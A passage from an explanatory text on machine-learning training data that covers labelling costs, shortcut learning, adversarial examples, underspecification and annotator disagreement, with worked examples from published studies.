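This is the loss from ordinary image recognition, except that the categories are the N texts in the batch and the right answer is the text that came with the picture. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 2 with its own text and 0 with two others. The probability of the right text is e²/(e² + 2), or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. A second loss is computed the same way for each text, with the pictures as the categories, and training reduces the average of the two. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each picture had 32,767 wrong texts.

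To classify a picture, a user writes a text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text with the highest score. Without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels, CLIP classified 76.2 per cent of the test pictures correctly, about the same as a well-known network trained on all of them.

CLIP's builders gave up control over what the labels describe. People who write captions seldom count the objects in a picture or say how far away they are, and CLIP did badly at both. It read only 88 per cent of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, no better than the simplest method that LeCun and colleagues tried in 1998. Radford and colleagues found almost no pictures like these digits in its training data. CLIP's users also have to do a small amount of specification themselves by wording the categories clearly, because a "crane" can be a bird or a machine.

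### Labels that models draft or write

In *Segment Anything* (2023), Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues at Meta used a model to help produce its own training data. At first, people clicked on objects in a picture, the model drew the outlines, and the people corrected them. The team retrained the model on the results several times, and the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14, compared with 79 for COCO's workers. Next, the model outlined the objects it could identify with high confidence, and people added those it had missed. In the last stage the model worked without help, and it drew 99.1 per cent of the 1.1 billion outlines in the finished collection this way.

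To check the quality, professional annotators improved all the outlines in 500 pictures. For 94 per cent of the outlines, the old and new versions overlapped by more than 90 per cent (the area they share, divided by the total area they cover together). This is good evidence that the outlines are usable, but the figure may be too high, because an annotator who starts from a plausible outline may leave small errors alone.

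The collection also omits category labels, so it records where an object's edges are but not whether the object is a pedestrian or a mannequin. People agree more readily on edges than on any other part of the task, and leaving out the categories removes much of the difficulty that made COCO expensive.

A model can also write the labels itself. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared an early version of ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at sorting tweets and news articles by features such as topic and the writer's position. With trained annotators' labels as the standard, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a worker's label cost.

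ImageNet's creators considered letting algorithms do part of the labelling but decided against it because, Li and Deng explain, such datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time". A model trained on another model's labels does tend to learn that model's mistakes, and a test that shares those mistakes will not reveal them. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, since *Segment Anything* avoided this limit by starting from human corrections and discarding outlines that the model drew inconsistently.

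### Text that nobody paid for

Language models get most of their examples without annotators, because the basic training task is to predict the next word of a text, and the answer is already in the text. Kandpal and Raffel asked what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour. A thousand words would then cost about $2.14, and a trillion about $2.1 billion.

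"The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data" estimates that, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The estimated ratio is about 300 for GPT-4. Some models fall outside the range, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training was unusually cheap and whose ratio is about 6,000.

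The estimate is very low for good writing. It puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas the publisher spent $32 million on one edition. But it is too high as an estimate of what a developer would have to pay to use the text, because writers produced most of it for other readers and many models can learn from the same page. Kandpal and Raffel argue that writers deserve compensation, but their figures are a better measure of the labour that went into the text than of what a fair payment would be.

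By the same method, typing CLIP's 400 million captions would take roughly 3.3 million hours and cost about $13 million, assuming 15 words per caption. Labels like these are cheap for the developer because other people have already written them.

### The market for expert data

By 2026 AI companies were also paying specialists for examples that the web does not supply. These specialists answer difficult questions, correct a model's work and write rubrics (lists of criteria for grading answers). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The lawyers' rate is about a hundred times the wage that Kandpal and Raffel assumed in the cost formula.

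Mercor, a company founded in 2023, hires such people and sells their work to AI developers. The most solid figures for its business come from financial documents seen by The Information for *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91 per cent of the 2026 revenue came from companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

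*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, wrongly describes the 70 per cent as growth over the same period a year earlier. It also reports that contractors receive about two-thirds of the revenue, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports $2 billion in "annual recurring revenue". That figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it isn't money that Mercor has already earned.

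Investors evidently expect the demand to last. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He argues that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge. He has an interest in that view, but the growth in revenue so far is consistent with it. The reliance on a few customers is a risk, since they could do the work themselves or find cheaper ways to train.

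Few contractors can be earning close to $400 an hour for a full day. Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or 20 minutes' pay at the lawyers' rate. Mercor's total for one day would still cover ImageNet's original plan six times, if that work were paid at $3.85 an hour.

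## From 2013: what the examples leave open

Even if every label is right, several rules can fit the same examples, and training may produce one that nobody intended. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the collected data but is not part of the target. A held-out test usually cannot expose a shortcut, because its examples come from the same source, so the shortcut works on them too.

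### The story of the tanks

Teachers often illustrate the problem with a story about the US Army. In one version, researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of them, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tested the network on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

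The tank story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of it for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the nationality of the tanks, and whether the tanks were in the sunny or the cloudy pictures. Branwen traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting at the talk that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody seems to have confirmed his guess. The talk may have been about a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose method appears to have removed differences in overall brightness before looking for tanks.

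Branwen also doubts that a modern network would make this exact mistake, partly because engineers often train on brightened and darkened copies of each picture. He accepts that unrepresentative data can mislead a network but says this does not seem to be a particularly serious or common problem in practice; however, at least one case from medicine was serious.

### Ink marks on skin

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), the dermatologist Julia Winkler and her colleagues tested how these marks affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had learned from more than 120,000 close-up pictures of skin labeled with diagnoses. The team photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin with violet ink. They also cropped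 the pictures to remove the ink.

| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 |

The moles were the same each time, so the ink must have caused most of the extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the training pictures of melanomas, which would have made it a good predictor of the label. The network still ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless mole 92 per cent of the time when both had ink, compared with 97 per cent without. Much of the increase in false alarms therefore came from the ink raising the scores of all the marked moles, which pushed many harmless ones over the warning threshold.

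### Texture and shape

Other shortcuts are harder to notice because they involve the object itself. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed people each picture for 0.3 seconds, asked them to choose one of 16 categories, and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

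When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, 22.1 per cent. The networks were also much worse than people at recognising plain black silhouettes.

One likely reason is that texture is often enough to predict ImageNet's labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. Its five guesses still included the right category for 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures.

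The team then repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, keeping the label. This left the shapes largely intact but made texture useless as a clue. The small-patch network scored only 10 per cent on such pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time. Another ResNet-50, trained on both kinds of picture and then again on the originals, reached 76.7 per cent on ImageNet with one guess per picture, slightly better than the usual 76.1 per cent. High accuracy therefore did not require a preference for texture.

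Texture is a less clear case of a shortcut than ink. Elephants do have elephant skin, and texture and shape rarely conflict in ordinary photographs. ImageNet's labels do not determine which should count when the two conflict.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify almost any picture by changing it so slightly that people would hardly notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. To make one, they took a picture x and a wrong label l, and searched for a small change r that minimised

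c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. Unlike training, this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, to make a wrong label more probable. In one set of pictures, the team made AlexNet label every object an ostrich. The typical change to a pixel, averaged over 64 pictures, was less than 1 per cent of the range from black to white.

The direction of the change matters more than its size. For one small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging 0.058 in size caused an error on every digit, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5 per cent. Adversarial examples also work on networks they were not designed for. Digits altered to fool a slightly larger network fooled this one 20 per cent of the time, although larger random noise never did.

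*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks add up many small contributions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of three million pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.001 × 0.01 × 3,000,000 = 30 to it. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.02.

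This explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why the network gives weight to such details. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the details are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. For a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each picture. For example, if the average is 0.2 and invisible changes can lower it by 0.5, the feature helps on ordinary pictures but tends to indicate the wrong label on altered ones.

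To test whether such features can support recognition by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels would look random to a person. They took each picture, say of a dog, chose a category at random, say "cat", and altered the picture invisibly until an existing network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10's ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with fewer categories, the figure was 87.9 per cent.

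In a harder version, every picture of a given category received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on what people can see would then label real dogs as cats. The new network still got 43.7 per cent of CIFAR-10's test pictures right. This is strong evidence that pictures contain predictive patterns that people do not notice. Ilyas and colleagues add that adversarial examples can also have other causes, and cite another researcher's examples that did not exploit useful features.

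*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation. A network may represent more features than it has units, so the features must overlap. An attacker can then slightly activate many unrelated features, whose overlaps add up to a large false signal for another feature. In small artificial networks, reducing the overlap made attacks less effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training against attacks reduced the overlap, and only with an indirect measure of it. They report that researchers still do not agree on the mechanism.

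The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) whether it is a mistake to use real patterns that people cannot recognise. The labels don't settle this, because a network can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts them. Engineers who do not want a network to depend on such patterns have to add a requirement. One way is adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture instead of on the original. It makes networks harder to fool but takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

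### Rebuilding the tests

A network's accuracy can fall even when nobody attacks it. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set as similar to the original as they could. A wide range of networks were 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on it. They did the same with ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and found drops of 11 to 14 points.

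Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the drop, that researchers had used the old tests so often that they had selected models to suit them. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. The results fit the counting argument about held-out tests, which implies that choosing among many models does limited harm. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that networks could not cope with even that small difference.

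Part of the drop came from how the team chose the pictures. They matched the new set to the old one using the share of online workers who agreed that a picture showed its category. With only about ten workers per picture, some unclear pictures score well by luck, so a new set can match the old one's scores and still be harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The replication is therefore better evidence that it is hard to sample from the same source twice than that the networks have a serious weakness.

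Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019, deliberately changing where the pictures came from. They asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, in specified rooms and from specified angles, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, covering 18,574 pictures, and puts the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet at about 40 to 45 percentage points. The licence forbids tuning models on the pictures, so that they remain a test of unfamiliar conditions.

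Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the pictures contain several objects, but the networks were built to name one. Cropping each picture to the right object recovered 10 to 15 points of the reported drop. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) takes this to show that backgrounds cause a large portion of the drop. Judging by Borji's figures, that portion seems to be a quarter to a third. Borji agrees with Barbu's team that networks do drastically worse on ObjectNet. Unfamiliar angles and positions probably account for much of the rest of the drop.

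### Models that differ only in their random numbers

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies a different source of failure. It uses "pipeline" to mean the whole training procedure, including the data, the architecture and the held-out test. An underspecified pipeline can return many models with about the same held-out error, and nothing in it favours one that behaves as the builders want on other inputs.

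One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Here N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone can catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Only this difference can be estimated from early data. If infections grow by about 10 per cent a day, β = 0.2 with D = 10 fits as well as β = 0.6 with D = 2, since both give 0.1. But the first pair gives a peak with about 15 per cent of the population infected, and the second gives one with about 1.5 per cent. The forecast depends on where the search for β and D starts.

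To look for the same problem in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained each network several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. After checking that the resulting models did equally well on the held-out test, they ran stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour the builders need. Some stress tests used altered or unfamiliar inputs. Others compared results for different groups of people, or changed one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed.

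They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also tested 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger network first trained on 300 million other pictures. Those copies shared this first stage and differed only in the random choices made during the final training on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation, which measures how much the copies typically differ from the average.

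| Test | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures. A copy's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on those pictures. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures.

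Language models had the same problem. The team trained BERT, a Google language model, from scratch with five different random seeds, then trained each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models matched people's judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. In the stress test, the models judged whether "a doctor is walking" was closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and likewise for other occupations. The correlation between the models' preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. It was not much higher in the more accurate models, so doing the task well did not require relying on gender associations.

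The team also tested a program that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 people. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, so the time and type of a test can predict an injury, whatever the result. But routines differ between hospitals, so a program that relies on one hospital's routines may fail at another. When the team shifted the recorded times and removed the less relevant tests, 15 versions of the program all did worse, by different amounts. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the times did equally well on the held-out test data.

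The medical images gave weaker evidence. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions seemed to vary more for one of the darker skin types, but the team calls that result exploratory.

### Why this is not just a mismatch

The usual explanation for such failures is a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. D'Amour and colleagues give the ink marks as an example. A surgeon who marks a mole may know things the picture does not show, such as the patient's history. The ink therefore carries information about the diagnosis, and a model must use it to reach the lowest error on data from the training source. Retraining with another seed should produce the same fault. Ignoring the ink would worsen the held-out score, so builders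 must either accept that loss or change the data.

In an underspecified pipeline, some of the models with the best held-out scores may already behave as the builders want, but identifying them is difficult. A further requirement, such as that the model ignore the time of a blood test, can then rule out the unwanted models without reducing held-out accuracy.

Changing the seed detects only some of these cases. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, while the copies typically differed from one another by only a few points. Even a lucky copy, two standard deviations above the average, would get only about a quarter of the pictures right. Every copy shared most of that failure, but this does not prove that the data forced it. Geirhos and colleagues found that every standard network they tested preferred texture, yet they trained one to use shape more without losing accuracy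 on ImageNet. A fault that every copy shares can therefore come from the architecture or the training method, which stay the same when the seed changes. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates the problem for this reason.

### What broader data can fix

More varied examples can rule out many shortcuts. If some pictures show pedestrians on striped crossings and others show them in car parks and on beaches, detecting striped crossings is no longer enough to match the labels. Branwen similarly argues, in discussing tanks, that few shortcuts work across a thousand categories and many photographers.

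The best-known evidence is CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the web. Radford and colleagues compared it with a network trained on ImageNet that had the same ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and the other network 32.6 per cent. This counts against Rosenfeld and Tsotsos's view that more data would not solve such problems, although their own example, a children's puzzle with words hidden in a drawing, was harder.

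CLIP differed from the other network in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference helped. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested the possible causes separately. For example, they recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet pictures and trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. The network trained on captions was not noticeably more robust. They concluded that the variety of CLIP's training pictures was the main cause, and that the captions, the loss and the number of pictures contributed little or nothing.

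Varied training data does not remove every ambiguity. Big Transfer had far more training pictures than ResNet-50 and did much better on every stress test, but its copies still varied 19 times as much on pictures with altered contrast as on ImageNet. Broad data can also contain shortcuts. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so written words are a good clue to the right caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence.

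Multimodal language models can also rely on what usually goes together. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. Five leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 17 per cent accuracy. They usually gave the number for the unaltered version. Telling the models to rely only on the picture raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points, so the errors were not simply due to careless instructions. Later models may do better.

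## From 2015: when people disagree about the right label

A shortcut can mislead a network even when every training label is correct. On some tasks it is unclear what a correct label would be, because competent annotators give different answers. Dataset builders usually collect several labels per example and keep the most common one, which hides the disagreement from the network and from anyone who reads its test score.

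Suppose ten people judge whether each of 100 online comments is toxic. They are unanimous on 70 comments and split 6 to 4 on the other 30. A program that always gives the majority's answer scores 100 per cent against the majority labels. The chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen annotator is lower:

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.88.

No program that gives one answer per comment can do better, because only four people, instead of six, would agree with any other answer to a split comment.

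The program can score 88 per cent overall and still do worse on the toxic comments. Suppose that 5 of the unanimous comments are toxic, and that the majority calls 15 of the split ones toxic. The program flags these 20 comments, but on average an annotator would call only 5 + 15 × 0.6 = 14 of them toxic, along with 6 comments that the program did not flag. By that annotator's labels, 30 per cent of the flags are wrong and the program misses 30 per cent of the toxic comments.

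### Why annotators disagree

Careless annotators tend to contradict themselves when asked the same question again, and to disagree with almost everyone across many examples. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) looked for such people among online workers who read sentences from medical texts and chose the relation between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". They removed the least clear sentences, so that workers weren't penalized for being given unclear ones, and then compared each worker's choices with everyone else's. They report that these measures were more than 90 per cent effective at identifying careless workers.

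When an input is ambiguous, careful people disagree about it but agree on similar examples. Aroyo and Welty's workers all chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that only hints at this by saying that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply.

Vague instructions or categories cause the same confusion across many examples. The workers, for instance, could not reliably tell "side effect" from "cause", whichever sentence they were reading.

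A real difference of view should persist when the same people answer again and when new people answer. It may also correlate with group membership. For instance, feminist and antiracist activists label hate speech differently from each other and from amateurs.

Asking annotators to explain their labels can help separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset for which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave a reason for each label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it rejects it on a second look. None of these checks is conclusive, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions may give the same wrong answer every time.

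### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 comments as follows:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 5 | 5 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 comments, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each of them calls 10 per cent of the comments toxic. If they did so at random, they would agree with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

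κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the annotators had instead agreed on 45 toxic and 45 harmless comments, the observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists this effect among the known paradoxes of agreement statistics, so it is best to report kappa with the table of counts used to calculate it.

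Raw agreement can be misleading. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement score of 92 per cent. A majority of annotators called 5 per cent of the tweets hate speech, but all the annotators did so for only 1.3 per cent. Most of the agreement was presumably about tweets that were obviously not hate speech.

### Pictures with several right labels

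Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. Six networks proposed labels for each picture. If all the proposals matched the original label, the team kept it, which left 24,889 pictures for people to check. Five people looked at each of these pictures with up to eight proposed labels and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each label. The team used a statistical method to estimate how often each person made mistakes and combined the answers accordingly.

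This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and left the other 3,163 without a label. About 29 per cent of the pictures that people checked, or 15 per cent of the whole set, had more than one right label. Some showed several objects, and others belonged to categories that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Networks had learned to guess which label ImageNet recorded when several were correct. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A program that chose among the correct labels at random would match the recorded one about 30 per cent of the time, but two leading networks matched it 71 per cent of the time. They had evidently learned patterns in the labelling process that are unrelated to recognising computers.

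By the new standard, the original labels were right for 90.0 per cent of the pictures, and the two best networks for 90.5 per cent. Gains on the original labels had also become a poorer guide to gains on the new ones. Among the weaker half of the networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 points among the stronger half.

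Beyer and colleagues could not find mistakes that the networks shared with the original label, because nobody checked the pictures on which they agreed. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues had people label every picture and found that 33 per cent had several right labels. Much of the increase came from their instructions. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they asked instead for objects that stand out at first sight.

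### Sentences that people read differently

A picture can have several right labels without anyone disagreeing, since everyone might accept both "monitor" and "keyboard". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied a task on which people do disagree. Annotators read one sentence, assume it is true, and judge how likely a second sentence is to be true. For example, if a woman is on a beach, she is almost certainly outside.

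They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and had 50 online workers rate each pair on a sliding scale. They then removed 14 workers whose ratings bore little relation to other people's, and 37 who had too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one cluster around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair. They fitted a single bell curve to the rest, then a mixture of up to several curves, and compared how well each predicted the ten. One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20 per cent a second cluster contained more than a fifth of the ratings. When the mixture used extra clusters, it usually predicted the ten ratings better than the single curve did. People disagreed, for instance, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

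People disagreed more when they had more context. In a further experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, and mistakes from tiredness could explain some of the rise. But sentences and paragraphs also produced more clearly separated clusters than single words did, which random mistakes would not do.

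### Toxicity scores against individual people

Gordon and colleagues measured how much such disagreement matters for classifying toxic comments. They used a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, with four to ten annotators for each comment. It included 100,696 repeated answers, in which an annotator judged a comment they had already judged.

They used the repeats to estimate p, the chance that an answer differs from the one that person would usually give. When there are two possible answers, a person's two judgements differ if exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

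r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2.

On comments that 55 to 60 per cent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so p, the chance that a person gives the opposite of their usual answer, is about 0.176. If s is the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic", the observed share who give that answer is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. When the observed share is 0.6, s is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 0.65 (the paper's worked example prints 0.54). Removing slips makes a 6 to 4 split slightly more lopsided, but most of the disagreement remains.

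The team next scored a program that always gives the majority's answer against these corrected individual answers. About 77 per cent of its "toxic" verdicts matched an individual's view, and it caught only 49 per cent of the cases in which an individual found a comment toxic. On four other tasks they measured its accuracy:

| Task | Accuracy of the majority's answer against individuals |
|---|---|
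| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% |
| Everyday objects in small photographs | 91.1% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.5% |
| Credibility of news articles | 62.6% |

Gordon and colleagues conclude that majority labels suit traditional tasks but not social ones. The two kinds of task do differ, but a loss of 9 points on photographs of cats and cars is not negligible.

Their best-known result scores programs by the chance that they rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The best published programs scored 0.95 against majority labels, while the majority labels themselves scored 0.73 against individuals. They call such scores the highest that any program could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of a ranking score, because a yes-or-no majority label discards the difference between a 6 to 4 split and a unanimous vote. In the example of 100 comments, yes-or-no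 answers score 0.81 against individuals, but ranking the comments by the share of people who object scores 0.94. A trained program they tested also fell from 0.97 to 0.73, and that result does not depend on how they built the ideal program.

### Disagreement as noise

The traditional response is to treat disagreement as an error and remove it with more votes, expert judges or clearer guidelines. More votes work well if there is a correct answer and people make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time and the majority of eleven 99 per cent. But if 60 per cent of the public find a comment toxic, extra votes only make it more certain that most people do.

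Votes also fail when most people make the same mistake. ImageNet's label for one picture was "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks nearly identical to the American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and showed that the snake in it was a sidewinder. The retinal specialists who graded photographs for Krause and colleagues found signs of disease that a majority had missed. Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" does not fit these cases, where keeping the wrong answers as alternative perspectives would only have preserved mistakes.

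Removing doubtful labels can also improve training. Beyer and colleagues discarded the roughly 10 per cent of training pictures whose labels did not match a strong network's predictions, and changed the loss so that a picture could have several labels. With longer training, these changes raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on the original test from 76.0 to 78.5 per cent.

The case for detailed guidelines is weaker, because they can produce agreement on a bad answer. Aroyo and Welty cite a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The guidelines for one dataset told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to record that she was in the capital even though she had left. Guidelines may also fail to produce agreement. In one study cited by Gordon and colleagues, giving annotators a definition of hate speech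 made little difference to how much they agreed.

Guidelines are most useful where a rule is incomplete and people would accept a reasonable decision about the missing case. Volkov and colleagues expected to write their guidelines in advance, but annotators kept raising new questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team added a tag for toys, drawings and other likenesses, so annotators could label the object consistently and still record that it was not a real gun.

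### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement is "not noise but signal" and that datasets should keep it. Leonardelli and colleagues count Plank (2022) among many researchers who have reached the same conclusion. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and argue that the search for one true label has become a "consensus trap".

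Experts cannot always settle which label is right. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the experts agreed with one another on only 30 per cent of the sentences. Where they agreed, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. Experts also tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even if the sentence did not state it. However, a reliable picture of the crowd's answers took about 15 workers per sentence, which is expensive for a large dataset.

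A network can learn the spread of answers from soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. If 60 per cent call a comment toxic and the network gives "toxic" the probability p, the loss is

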